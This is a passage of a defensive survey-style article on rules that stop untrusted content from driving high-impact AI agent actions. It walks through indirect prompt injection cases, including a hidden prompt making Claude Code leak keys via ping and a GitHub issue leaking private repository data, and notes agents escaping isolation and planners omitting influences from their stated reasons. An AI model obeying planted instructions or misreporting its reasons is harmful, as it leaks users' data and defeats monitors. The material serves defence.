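# Security invariants for AI agents that keep untrusted information from authorising high-impact actions

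## What does the rule say, and why do agents need one?

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it call tools repeatedly until it finishes a task. The tools might read a mailbox, search the web, edit files or move money. Much of what an agent reads is untrusted information, meaning content that someone outside the user's and the developer's control could have written. Language models cannot reliably tell such content apart from the instructions they should follow. Some of the agent's tool calls are high-impact actions, meaning that they could do serious harm or are hard to undo. Security researchers have proposed a rule that untrusted information must not drive a high-impact action in any run of the agent, however cleverly an attacker words that information.

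### The agent loop

Suppose a developer gives a bookkeeping assistant four tools: `read_email` fetches messages from the firm's inbox, `read_supplier_ledger` looks up the firm's own records of its suppliers, `pay(account, amount)` sends money from the firm's bank account, and `send_message` writes to other people. A user asks the assistant to pay today's invoice from a supplier the firm has bought from for years.

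The agent then follows the loop that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request. It turns this text into tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text) and sends them to the model, which generates new tokens. The reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call. The model cannot run a tool itself, so if it requests `read_email`, the surrounding program runs that function, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer text. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

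Each prompt is an exact prefix of the next one, so an email that the assistant reads at the second step is still part of the model's input at the tenth. The assistant also does the consequential work inside the loop, so it has already sent the money by the time the user reads "I have paid the invoice".

A language model receives everything as one stream of text. Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role, such as developer or user, to indicate how much weight it should carry, but the label has only as much effect as the model's training gives it. As a result, models will follow any instructions that reach them, whether from the operator or somebody else, as Willison (2025) describes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers dealt with it by using prepared statements, which send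 the command and the data separately so that the data cannot become part of the command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, points out that language models have no such separation.

### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks in which a user's input overrode the operator's instructions in applications built on GPT-3. According to *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), Greshake and colleagues later introduced the indirect form. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants content in a resource that an agent later reads, such as a web page, a shared document, or a comment in a code file. The attacker does not need to interact with the agent and, as *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) notes, has no control over whether or when the agent reads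 the content.

Email is the easiest case to picture because anyone can send one. In Willison's example, the sender addresses the user's assistant, claims that the user wants his password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from the inbox, and thanks the assistant for doing a great job.

Attacks of this kind have worked on real products. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses one in which a prompt hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys from a settings file and pass them to `ping`, a command that checks whether a server responds. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its developers had mistakenly exempted `ping`. The command looks up a server's address before contacting it, and that look-up carried the keys off the machine.

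Computer security has an older name for this pattern, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. In the original case, described by Norm Hardy in 1988, a compiler had permission to write to files in a system directory that also held the billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system had confirmed that the compiler could write there, but nothing checked whose request it was carrying out.

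The bookkeeping assistant is a deputy in this sense. A stranger who emails the firm can't access its bank account, but the assistant can, and a check on whether the assistant may make payments will pass no matter who initiated the payment. Ordinary permission lists can also help the attacker. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, who said that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier because the commands the agent needed were already on them.

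### What training and filters achieve

Developers mostly respond by training models to ignore planted instructions and by filtering what the models read. Training helps. *TRACER* (2026), which tests one training method on a small open model solving mathematics problems, reports that training cut the success rate of attacks placed in retrieved documents from 65.5% to 6.1%. Frontier models are also improving. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, as its most robust model on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

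Yet training has made the attack rarer without ruling it out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the public competition that provides the largest body of evidence. In it, 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%). An attack counted as a success only if the agent both carried out a harmful action and concealed it. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. The participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which many real attackers cannot, so the rates probably overstate how often a casual attempt would work and are better evidence of what determined people can find.

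Weaker models do much worse. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers several model families, reports that 19.6% of runs were compromised on average, and 41.9% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in only 8.4% of runs, but it still failed to complete many users' tasks under attack, with its completion rate falling from 75.0% to 52.6%.

Part of the difficulty is that the ability people want in a model, following instructions written in ordinary language, is also what makes it vulnerable. *A Layered Security Framework* credits Perez and Ribeiro with the early finding that no training objective then known could remove the vulnerability without also damaging legitimate instruction-following. Resistance learned in training also carries over unevenly to other kinds of attack. In the *TRACER* experiments, malicious follow-up messages succeeded 18% of the time against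 a model trained to resist them, and 53% of the time when the same attacks arrived as retrieved text. Adding more training examples does not reliably help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger set of attacks may be the same attack repeated many times.

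Filters that look for instructions embedded in data have a similar record, since attackers can reword their text until it passes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. The conjecture is based on years of broken defences in computer vision and then in language models. A better architecture could still prove it wrong, but the attacks reported so far give no sign of this. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

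### A failure rate and an invariant

Suppose a developer reports that a harmful action X happened in 2% of tests. This figure estimates $\Pr_{r \sim D}[X \text{ occurs in } r]$, where $r$ is a run of the agent and $D$ is the mixture of runs that the testers happened to draw from. The estimate can change if they draw from a different mixture.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges limits in its prompt injection test. The security company Gray Swan took 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents, had an automated attacker write an injection at a chosen point in each, and replayed the run on the target model from there. The attacker had practised against Claude models, so the report cautions against using the results to compare models from different companies. Each attack goal also had to be achievable in a single turn, so the score does not cover slower attacks that build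 up over several steps.

Real attackers choose their own mixture of attacks and can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently succeeds 0.5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.995^{200}$, or about 63%. Attempts are seldom independent, since an injection that fails once may fail every time for the same reason, but persistence does help attackers in practice. VentureBeat cites a test by the security firm Promptfoo of jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model out of its own restrictions. Against GPT-5.2, an older model, the success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the testers could work over several turns. This is why Willison is unimpressed by products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security.

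An invariant is a condition that must hold in every possible run: for all $r$ in $R$, X does not occur in $r$. A single run that contains X disproves the invariant, but no number of clean test runs can prove it, because $R$ includes runs with emails that no tester has thought of.

Nobody knows how to guarantee that a large language model will never output a request for a prohibited action. But a monitor, which is ordinary code outside the model, can check each tool call before it runs and block it. If every call passes through the monitor, and the monitor blocks every call that would carry out a prohibited action, then no such action happens, whatever the model outputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this with an operating system, which treats the programs it runs as untrusted and restricts what they can do. On this view, a prohibited action that the monitor blocks in time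 does not violate the invariant, so the invariant holds in every run, even if an injection makes the model request such an action in 2% of runs or in half of them.

The guarantee holds only if the monitor sees every relevant call and works correctly, and if the policy forbids the right actions. An agent can also satisfy many invariants while failing at its job, as a bookkeeping assistant that never pays anybody would.

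### The slogan and its ancestor

The short wording of the rule comes from *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a December 2025 survey of agent security by Shi, Du and colleagues. They give "low-trust beliefs must not drive high-risk permissions" as an example of a testable invariant, where a belief is roughly whatever the agent has taken in as true. They argue that the dependable place for a control is the point where the system grants or refuses permission, because some false information will always get into an agent and nobody can verify how a language model gets from information to intention. They find that existing permission systems mostly ignore where the information behind a request came from. They also give a formal version of the rule and name Biba-style integrity as its nearest classical counterpart. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model was meant to stop less reliable data in a computer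 from corrupting more reliable data, and the agent rule applies the same idea to actions.

The terms "low-trust", "drive" and "high-risk" still need definitions, and a careless definition of any of them can leave the agent useless or unprotected.

### Who the attacker is

Most work on the rule shares a threat model, a set of assumptions about who might attack and how. It assumes that the user and the developer are honest and that the tools' code works correctly. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the model and that the model has no hostile aims of its own, though it may be easy to fool. An attacker can act only by writing some of the data the agent reads, at any length and as often as they like, and may also know how the agent works.

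Mistakes the model makes without an attacker fall outside this threat model. If the assistant misreads €1,840 as €18,400 on a genuine invoice, the error is a real problem for the firm, but other safeguards are needed to prevent it.

Some papers consider a wider range of threats. Shi and colleagues allow the attacker to control user prompts and tool descriptions as well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model itself as untrusted and argues that the system should block prohibited actions whatever their cause, including model errors and misaligned objectives. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations, got around their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A monitor may help against such behaviour too, but a rule about untrusted information offers little protection when an agent goes wrong on trusted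 inputs.

In the bookkeeping example, the user's request and the ledger are trusted. Only the firm's staff can edit the ledger, which holds the supplier's correct account number. The inbox is untrusted because anyone can send to it, and `pay` is a high-impact action because a bank transfer is hard to reverse. The inbox contains the supplier's invoice for €1,840 and a second email, written by an attacker posing as the supplier, with "updated" bank details. A plausible account number is enough to send the money to the wrong place, even if the email contains nothing that looks like a command. The assistant can avoid this by taking the account number from the ledger, but the amount appears only in the invoice, which came through the same inbox as the attacker's email.

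## How can the rule be written so that a recorded run either keeps it or breaks it?

A program that checks a run against the rule needs a trace, which is a record of the run's events in order. It also needs a way to tell from the trace which information was low-trust, which actions were high-risk and which information led to which action. Shi and colleagues provide both in the first version of their paper, from December 2025, for an agent that states its reasons before it acts. They call their scheme the belief-intention-permission model, after the three stages between reading something and acting on it.

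### Events, beliefs and plans

A trace in this model contains five kinds of event:

- `recv(p)`: the agent receives some content `p`, such as an email.
- `plan(ξ)`: the planner, which is the model that chooses the next tool call, proposes an action and gives its reasons.
- `permit(α)`: the system grants permission for the action `α`.
- `exec(α)`: the action runs.
- `log(μ)`: the system writes a record `μ`.

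The agent forms beliefs from the content it receives. Each belief is a pair $(\varphi, \lambda)$, where $\varphi$ is what the agent has taken in ("the supplier's account number is X") and $\lambda$ is a label recording the content's source, kind, age and the path it took to the agent. The program around the model attaches the label when the content comes in, so the model cannot influence it.

A plan holds the proposed action, its arguments, its target and a justification. The justification includes `just.uses`, a machine-readable list of the beliefs the planner relied on. If the bookkeeping assistant plans to pay the supplier, an accurate list would include the user's request, the ledger entry that supplied the account number and the emailed invoice that supplied the amount.

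Two functions then sort beliefs and actions. The trust function combines a score for the evidence behind a belief, $\tau_{\text{epi}}$, with a status for its source, $\tau_{\text{prov}}$:

$$\text{Trust}(\varphi,\lambda)=\begin{cases}\text{High} & \text{if } \tau_{\text{epi}}(\varphi)\ge\theta \text{ and } \tau_{\text{prov}}(\lambda)\in\{\text{attested},\text{verified}\}\\ \text{Low} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

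Unknown and unsigned sources count as unverified. A belief must pass both tests, so no amount of apparent evidence can make up for an unverified source. The forged email with "updated" bank details is therefore rated Low, however convincing it is. A badly designed evidence score can make the system too strict, but it cannot let that email through.

The risk function $\rho(\alpha)$ classifies actions by their consequences, again as High or Low. Shi and colleagues give posting to the outside world, writing to external networks and destroying files as examples of High.

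### The rule and Theorem 1

With these definitions the rule becomes a condition on traces. No run may contain an execution of a high-risk action whose closest preceding plan cites a belief with Low trust. Write the trace as $e_1,\dots,e_n$, and for each execution $e_i$ let $\xi_{j(i)}$ be the last plan that comes before it. The trace keeps the rule if, for every $i$,

$$e_i=\text{exec}(\alpha)\ \text{and}\ \rho(\alpha)=\text{High}\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{Trust}(\varphi,\lambda)=\text{High for every }(\varphi,\lambda)\text{ in }\xi_{j(i)}\text{'s list.}$$

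A short program can check a run against the rule in one pass, because it only has to store the most recent plan. It can also identify the exact event that broke the rule. Because the plan comes before the execution, a monitor that reads the same events as they happen can stop the action before it executes.

Shi and colleagues give the monitor three policy rules:

- **R1.** Deny a high-risk action if its plan cites a low-trust belief.
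- **R2.** Deny it if the justification is missing or the monitor cannot verify it.
- **R3.** If the action is high-risk and all the cited beliefs are high-trust, ask a human.

R2 is needed because an empty list would otherwise satisfy the formula trivially. R3 is needed because the rule concerns where beliefs came from, and a belief from a verified source can still be wrong. Together, the three rules prevent any high-risk action from running on the agent's authority alone. Even if the user typed in the amount and the assistant took the account number from the ledger, somebody would still have to approve the payment.

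Theorem 1 is the claim that such a monitor makes the rule hold in every run. It calls an intention "low-trust-derived" if its plan's list contains at least one Low belief, and it states that no high-risk execution can follow from one. The proof sketch has three steps:

1. Every execution comes after a plan, and the plan's list over-approximates the beliefs the planner consumed. In other words, the list may name too many beliefs but never too few.
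2. If any belief on the list is Low, the monitor returns a denial, so the `permit` event cannot appear in the trace.
3. The trust function is monotone, which means that weaker evidence or a worse source can never raise trust, so an attacker gains nothing by stripping away information about where content came from. Omissions count as Low. Without a `permit` event, the execution is unreachable.

O1 is the duty to label everything that comes in. Shi and colleagues use O2 both for the planner's duty to name the beliefs it consumed and, elsewhere, for the requirement that a human or some further attestation approve actions that are both high-trust and high-risk. They warn that the theorem fails if a deployer weakens condition A1, for example by making justifications optional. Only I3 then protects the agent. I3 is static least privilege, the older practice of giving a program no more permissions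 than its job needs. A bookkeeping assistant needs permission to make payments, so I3 would not stop it from paying the attacker.

The second and third steps describe ordinary code, which a developer can inspect and test, but the first is a claim about what a language model will write.

### The GitHub incident, event by event

Shi and colleagues apply the model to an attack on users of GitHub, a site where programmers store code in public and private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, usually a bug report or a question, on a public repository. GitHub offers a server that lets agents work with repositories through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.

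Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrated the attack on repositories set up for the purpose. The researchers placed a malicious issue on a public repository. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent read the malicious issue, fetched information from the user's private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that anyone could read. The leaked details included the user's salary, plan to move to South America and private project names.

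Nobody had tampered with the server or its tools. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Shi and colleagues simplify the run to one high-risk action, posting a secret file from the private repository in a comment on the public issue. The table shows their reconstruction with and without the rule.

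| Event | What happens | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `recv` | The agent reads the malicious issue, which carries an unverified label and so has Low trust | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| `plan` | The planner proposes to post the secret file and lists the issue among its reasons | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| `permit` | The system decides whether the comment may run | Allowed, because the agent may read the private repository and may post public comments | Denied, or sent to a human |
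| `exec` | The comment appears in public | The secret leaks | Unreachable |

The injection works on the model in both columns. The rule makes a difference only at the third event, where the permission system would otherwise check only the agent's permissions, not the reasons for the request.

The phrase "or sent to a human" is an inconsistency in the paper. R1 requires denial here, but the paper's table of the incident allows the comment to be either denied or sent to a human. If a human approves it, the trace contains the kind of execution that Theorem 1 rules out.

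### The same rule blocks an ordinary reply

Suppose a stranger files an honest issue asking how to install the Pacman game, and the maintainer tells the agent to answer it. The question is an unverified tool return, so it is Low. The agent plans to post a comment explaining the installation, and it lists the question among its reasons because any answer has to rely on the question. Posting in public is high-risk, so R1 denies the reply for the same reason it denied the leak.

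One trace's comment contains a private file that the maintainer never asked the agent to open, and the other's contains installation instructions. That difference matters a great deal to the maintainer, but the rule depends only on the trust of the cited beliefs and the risk of the action, which are the same in both traces. The bookkeeping assistant has the same problem with a genuine invoice, because the amount comes from an email, so an accurate list of the beliefs behind the payment includes a Low belief.

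Either classifying public comments as Low risk or treating the issue as High would allow both the reply and the leak.

GitHub's own defences run into this conflict too. GitHub (2025) announced a "Lockdown mode" for its MCP server, which returns an error when an agent tries to read an issue on a public repository if the issue's author lacks permission to change the code. This stops the attack at the `recv` event, but it also prevents the agent from reading any bug report from an outsider.

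GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a later system with finer settings. It ranks content by its author's relationship to the repository and by whether a maintainer has vetted it, and hides anything below a chosen level from the agent. GitHub Next suggests lowering that level for agents that sort incoming issues, because they "need to read community input". A regular contributor's issue then reaches the agent whether or not it was written in good faith.

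These filters enforce a simpler invariant than the one in Theorem 1: no `recv` event may deliver content below the chosen level. This can be checked without knowing why the planner acted as it did, but it does not restrict what the agent may do with the content it receives. GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter cannot yet prevent leaks from one repository to another.

After the demonstration, Invariant Labs proposed a rule that does address such leaks. It allows an agent to access only one repository per session. A trace keeps the rule if all tool calls in a session that act on repositories name the same repository and owner. The rule would have stopped the Pacman attack when the agent turned from the public repository to a private one, and it would allow the reply about installation. It needs no trust labels or list of reasons, because the repository names appear in the arguments of the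 calls.

The rule is also narrower: it would forbid harmless work that spans two repositories, and it would permit a malicious issue to make the agent delete files in the repository where the issue was posted. It works for the GitHub leak because a developer could describe such a leak in advance as data crossing from one repository to another. No equally simple description distinguishes a payment to a forged account from a payment to a real one.

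### The planner writes its own list

Theorem 1 depends on the list in each plan being complete, but the planner writes that list, and the planner is what the attacker is trying to fool. If the malicious issue persuades the model to post the secret file and to give only the user's request as its reason, the plan appears to be based entirely on trusted beliefs, so it passes R1. It also passes R2, because it includes a justification and the belief named there exists. The proof treats omissions as Low, but software can only do this for omissions it can detect. An empty list is easy to detect. Detecting that one entry is missing from a list of four would require information about what influenced the model, which the list was supposed to provide.

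The omission does not have to be deliberate. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether models record what shapes their answers. They gave 15 open-weight models questions with a cue about the user's preferences, such as a political leaning. The same text appeared sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the result of a tool call. They counted how often the answer followed the preference although the written reasoning never recorded a decision to do so.

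On all 15 models, this happened more often when the cue came from a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Nearly all untrusted information reaches an agent through tool results, so the models disclosed least about the source that matters most to the rule.

When the researchers told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the difference between the two channels shrank on seven models and grew on four. On the three Qwen 3.5 models, it shrank mostly because they began to leave out more of what came from the user. Earlier work reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that the faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning varies with the task, so a planner that keeps good lists in one job may not do so in another.

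This evidence is indirect because Gema and colleagues studied free-form reasoning about opinions, with no attacker. A required field in each tool call might prompt fuller answers. Still, Theorem 1 requires a list that never omits anything, so one omission is enough for an attacker.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that requires something close to `just.uses`. Its monitor adds fields to each tool so that the agent must state where each argument's value came from and whether it copied, derived or generated that value. The paper describes these statements as "self reported by the agent and not fully trusted on their own", and the system checks them. One check searches the text of every earlier untrusted result for the argument's value. If the agent claims that an account number came from the user, but the number appears word for word in an email,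 the check exposes the false claim.

On the paper's own benchmark, the full system, which adds a trained classifier and a second language model as a judge, blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs. These rates describe a particular set of runs and don't establish an invariant. The text search also detects an attacker's influence only when it leaves a recognisable string. It would miss an email that persuades the assistant to pay a genuine supplier twice, because the call would contain no foreign value.

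A stricter remedy is to have the monitor make the list instead of the planner. The monitor assumes that every plan relied on everything the model has read so far, and gives the plan the lowest trust level among those inputs, called the context label. This list can't omit anything the model read, so the first step of the proof depends only on whether ordinary code labels every input. The drawback is that a single email makes every later plan in the run Low, even plans unrelated to it.

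### Influence through an earlier plan

The words "closest preceding plan" leave another gap, one that remains even if every list is honest. The actual GitHub attack took several tool calls, where Shi and colleagues model only one. Suppose it produces the following trace:

1. `recv`: the user asks the agent to look at the open issues. Trust is High.
2. `recv`: the agent reads the malicious issue, which asks for a section about the author. Trust is Low.
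3. `plan`: the planner decides to collect facts about the author and then publish them, and it proposes to read a private repository first. It lists the issue among its reasons.
4. `exec`: the agent reads the private repository. Reading is low-risk, so R1 does not apply.
5. `recv`: the private file arrives from a verified source. Trust is High.
6. `plan`: the planner proposes to publish the facts in a pull request. It lists the private file and its own earlier decision to publish.
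7. `exec`: the pull request appears in public. This action is high-risk.

The closest plan before event 7 is event 6, which lists a file from a verified source and one of the agent's own decisions. If the system counts the agent's own decisions as trusted, the trace keeps the rule even though the private data is now public. R3 would still require a human to approve the pull request, but that person would see only trusted reasons listed for it.

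The remedy is to make labels persist. If a plan cites a Low belief, the decision it records must be Low, and so must anything that later relies on that decision. The decision in event 3 would then be Low because it cites the issue, event 6 would cite a Low belief, and R1 would deny the pull request. The same has to apply to notes the agent saves and summaries it writes of its own work, or an attacker's instruction could lose its label by passing through one of them. Sequeira and colleagues' classifier uses a related measure of how far a value has travelled through untrusted sources before it reaches a tool call.

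Persistent labels raise the question of whether the contents of the file opened in event 5 should become Low too. The attacker influenced which file the agent opened but wrote none of it. The answer depends on what it means for information to drive an action. That definition also determines how to treat influence that no plan cites.

A simpler fault appears when an agent plans several actions before carrying them out. If it plans a payment, then plans a ledger look-up, then makes the payment, the closest preceding plan is the one for the look-up, so the checker would examine the wrong list. Since each plan names its action, the rule should refer to the closest preceding plan *for that action*.

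### What the log has to contain

Shi and colleagues also specify a minimal log so that someone can check the rule after a run. Each entry records the time, the type of event, any action, the monitor's decision (permit, deny or ask a human) and the reason for it. For every belief on a plan's list, the entry also records an identifier, the label, the evidence score, the status of the source and the resulting trust level. They state that this is enough to trace any execution back to its beliefs.

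It is enough to trace an execution back to the beliefs that the planner *listed*. An auditor could recompute their trust levels and confirm that no high-risk execution followed a plan citing a Low belief. The auditor would also need the table of risk levels in force at the time, since the log does not record $\rho(\alpha)$.

A fuller record would let the auditor test the lists themselves. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, the record of a tool call should include the selected tool, the argument values, the result and whatever later used that result. The minimal format has no separate fields for arguments or results. With those fields, an auditor could search earlier emails for the account number in a payment, or notice that a public comment contained text from a private file.

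According to GitHub's documentation, its integrity filter logs each item it withholds from the agent. The log entry records the server and tool that returned the item, the author's username and relationship to the repository, the item's integrity tags and the reason for withholding it. The filter observes these facts itself, so the log doesn't depend on the model's account of its own reasoning. The log covers only withheld items, so it can't be used to explain an action based on something the filter let through.

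### From a rule to a ratio

In February 2026 Shi and colleagues published a new version of the paper that replaces the rule on traces with a number, the safety margin ratio. The two-level trust function becomes a set of scores, and the ratio divides trust by risk:

$$\text{SMR}=\frac{T_B\cdot T_I}{R_P}$$

Here $T_B$ is trust in the belief, a number from 0 to 1 calculated by multiplying scores for the source, the model's confidence and how consistent the model's conclusions are when it is asked repeatedly. $T_I$ is trust in the intention, which depends on the tool and what it is likely to return. $R_P$ is the highest of three risk scores, for how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how far its effects could spread. The system intervenes if the ratio falls below a threshold.

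The paper works through two cases. The first concerns the Doubao AI Phone, whose built-in agent reportedly caused apps such as WeChat and Alipay to freeze many users' accounts in December 2025. Users had asked it to grab tickets or flash-sale items, and it tapped the screen so fast that the apps took it for a bot. The request came from the user, so $T_B = 1.0$. Shi and colleagues give the intention a score of 0.9, the inhumanly fast execution a score of 0.2 and the risk a score of 0.9, which results in

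$$\frac{1.0\times0.9\times0.2}{0.9}=0.2,$$

well below their threshold of 1.2.

In the second case, an advertisement on a web page contains a hidden instruction for the agent to transfer money. The source scores 0.1 and the model's confidence that it read the instruction correctly is 0.9, so $T_B = 0.09$. The intention scores 0.3 and the risk is 1.0. The ratio is $0.09\times0.3/1.0=0.027$, which is below the threshold of 1.5.

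Both calculations are correct but uninformative, because the thresholds are too high for actions this risky to pass. $T_B$ cannot exceed 1, and the other trust scores appear to have the same maximum. The highest possible ratio is then $1/0.9\approx1.11$ for an action with a risk of 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1.2, and exactly 1 for an action with a risk of 1.0, which is below the threshold of 1.5. Even a transfer that the user had requested, with perfect trust scores, would fail the same test as the hidden advertisement. No action with a risk above about 0.83 could pass a threshold of 1.2, and for a threshold of 1.5 the limit is about 0.67.

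Elsewhere, the same version gives another condition: the system grants an action if its risk does not exceed the current level of trust. That amounts to a threshold of 1, and a fully trusted transfer would only just pass. But full trust is hard to reach because the scores are multiplied. Five scores of 0.95 multiply to about 0.77, which is too low for an action with a risk of 0.9.

In the second case, the ratio is far below the threshold and the paper's condition for granting permission is not met, so the system should refuse the transfer. Instead, it warns the user that a transfer command came from a web page and asks whether to proceed. A user who clicks "yes" lets untrusted information drive a high-impact action. The prompt may be a reasonable design, since it shows where the command came from, but it replaces a prohibition with a request for approval.

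A graded score does allow a public comment and a bank transfer to be treated differently, whereas the original two-level rule must treat them alike once it classes public comments as high-risk. Suppose a question from a regular contributor earns a combined trust of 0.5, and replying in a public comment has a risk of 0.3. The ratio of trust to risk is about 1.67, so the agent may reply. A bank transfer based on the same message has a risk of 1.0, so its ratio is 0.5 and it fails.

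However, the verdict now depends on numbers that nobody knows how to measure precisely. If the comment's risk were 0.5 instead of 0.3, its ratio would fall to 1.0 and the agent could not reply. Some of the scores also depend on the attacker's text. The forged email about the supplier's bank details is short, plain and unambiguous, so a model may read it with high confidence and reach the same conclusion each time. The paper's method also gives simpler text from external tools a higher safety score. The score for the source still counts against the email, but the other scores can't be relied on to do so. Shi and colleagues list confidence measures that attackers cannot fake as an open problem.

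The Doubao case shows another way a score can go wrong. One remedy proposed there is to add random delays between taps so that the agent's behaviour looks more human. The delays raise the trust score, and may well keep the account from being frozen, because they make the agent harder for the app to recognise.

A trace still either keeps or breaks the rule that the ratio must stay above a threshold, as long as the log contains the scores. But a trace that keeps the rule shows only that the recorded scores produced a high enough ratio. Under the original rule, a single unverified source on the list was enough to stop a high-risk action, and no other score could outweigh it.

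## When does untrusted information count as driving an action?

A trust label or score is of little use until somebody decides which information an action depended on. Dependence can be defined in at least four ways, which can give different answers for the same payment. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant reads the inbox, finds the supplier's genuine invoice for €1,840, takes the account number from the ledger and calls `pay(ledger_account, 1840)`. The user is happy with the result, but whether an email drove the payment depends on the definition.

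### Four meanings and one payment

The weakest test is whether the planner cites an email as a reason for its action. By this test, the payment breaks the rule only if the planner lists the invoice as a reason. *From Agent Traces to Trust* separates the evidence that supports a decision from the things that influenced it, and notes that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. A list of reasons records supporting evidence at best, so this test can miss an attacker who influences the decision without providing any.

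A second test is whether untrusted information was copied into the action's arguments, which security researchers call explicit flow. If an agent makes a payment using an amount from an email and an account number from a trusted source, untrusted information drove the amount but not the account number. A developer can therefore set a separate condition for each argument, such as requiring the account number to come from a trusted source.

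Now suppose the supplier charges a fixed fee, which the ledger also records, and the user has said to pay it if the invoice has arrived. The assistant copies nothing from the inbox into the call, but whether the firm pays still depends on an email. This is implicit flow, in which information affects the choice of action without appearing in it. A test for copying would allow this payment unless it also counted implicit flow.

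The strictest test, called noninterference, requires that untrusted information make no difference at all. The assistant's payments would have to be the same whatever strangers had written to the firm. This covers copying and choosing, as well as influence that leaves no action to inspect, such as an email that persuades the assistant not to pay.

### Labels and the join rule

In 1976 Dorothy Denning described information flow with a lattice, which is a set of labels with an order and a rule for combining them. The order, written $\sqsubseteq$, determines where data may flow. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses the labels $T$ (trusted) and $U$ (untrusted) for integrity, with $T \sqsubseteq U$. Trusted data may therefore flow anywhere, but untrusted data may flow only into untrusted places.

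When a computation combines several pieces of data, its result receives their join, written $\sqcup$. This is the lowest label that is at or above all of theirs:

$$T \sqcup T = T, \qquad T \sqcup U = U \sqcup U = U.$$

A result is therefore untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. A finer lattice labels each item with the set of people who could have written it, and the join is the union of those sets. If Ana and Ben can edit the ledger, and Ben and a supplier can edit a price list, any of the three could have influenced what the assistant computes from both.

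Joining the labels of a call's arguments catches explicit flow. To catch implicit flow, a system also needs a label for the circumstances in which the call happens. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's plan step by step, as if it were a short program. For a step that uses the variables $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it computes

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = pc \sqcup \lambda(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \lambda(x_n),$$

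where $\lambda(x)$ is the label of a variable and $pc$, the program-counter label, covers the data that decided whether the step would run. The fixed-fee payment looks like this:

```
if invoice_arrived(email):
    pay(ledger_account, ledger_fee)
```

Both arguments have the label $T$, but the condition depends on an email, so $pc = U$ inside the branch. The step's label is $U \sqcup T \sqcup T = U$, so the system rejects the payment if `pay` requires trusted inputs.

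The same reasoning determines whether the contents of a private file are still trusted after a stranger's issue leads the agent to open it, as in the GitHub attack. They stay trusted if only copying counts, because the attacker wrote none of them, but become untrusted if implicit flow counts too, because the attacker chose the file. Costa and colleagues count implicit flow, so they label the result of a tool call with the join of the labels on the data the tool read, the arguments and the decision to make the call.

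Biba's integrity model offers two ways to use such labels. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data less trusted than itself or write to anything more trusted. The bookkeeping assistant could then pay suppliers but never open the inbox. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) similarly keeps low-integrity information out of the planning phase. However, Costa and colleagues find that the practical version of its system still lets implicit flows affect plans.

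Biba's low-water-mark policy lets a program read anything, but the program's trust level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read. Under this policy, the assistant could open the inbox but could not make a payment afterwards. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies the policy to agents that write Haskell programs. Each computation has a current label that changes as the computation reads. In one example, a program fetches a page from an untrusted site, then stops with an error when it tries to write to the user. The context label works in the same way.

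### Noninterference compares two runs

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. Researchers often use it for secrecy, where it requires that changing a secret makes no difference to what an outsider can observe. For integrity, it requires that changing what strangers write makes no difference to the protected actions. Let $\text{in}_T(r)$ be the trusted inputs of a run $r$, and let $\text{act}_H(r)$ be its sequence of high-impact actions with their arguments. The condition is

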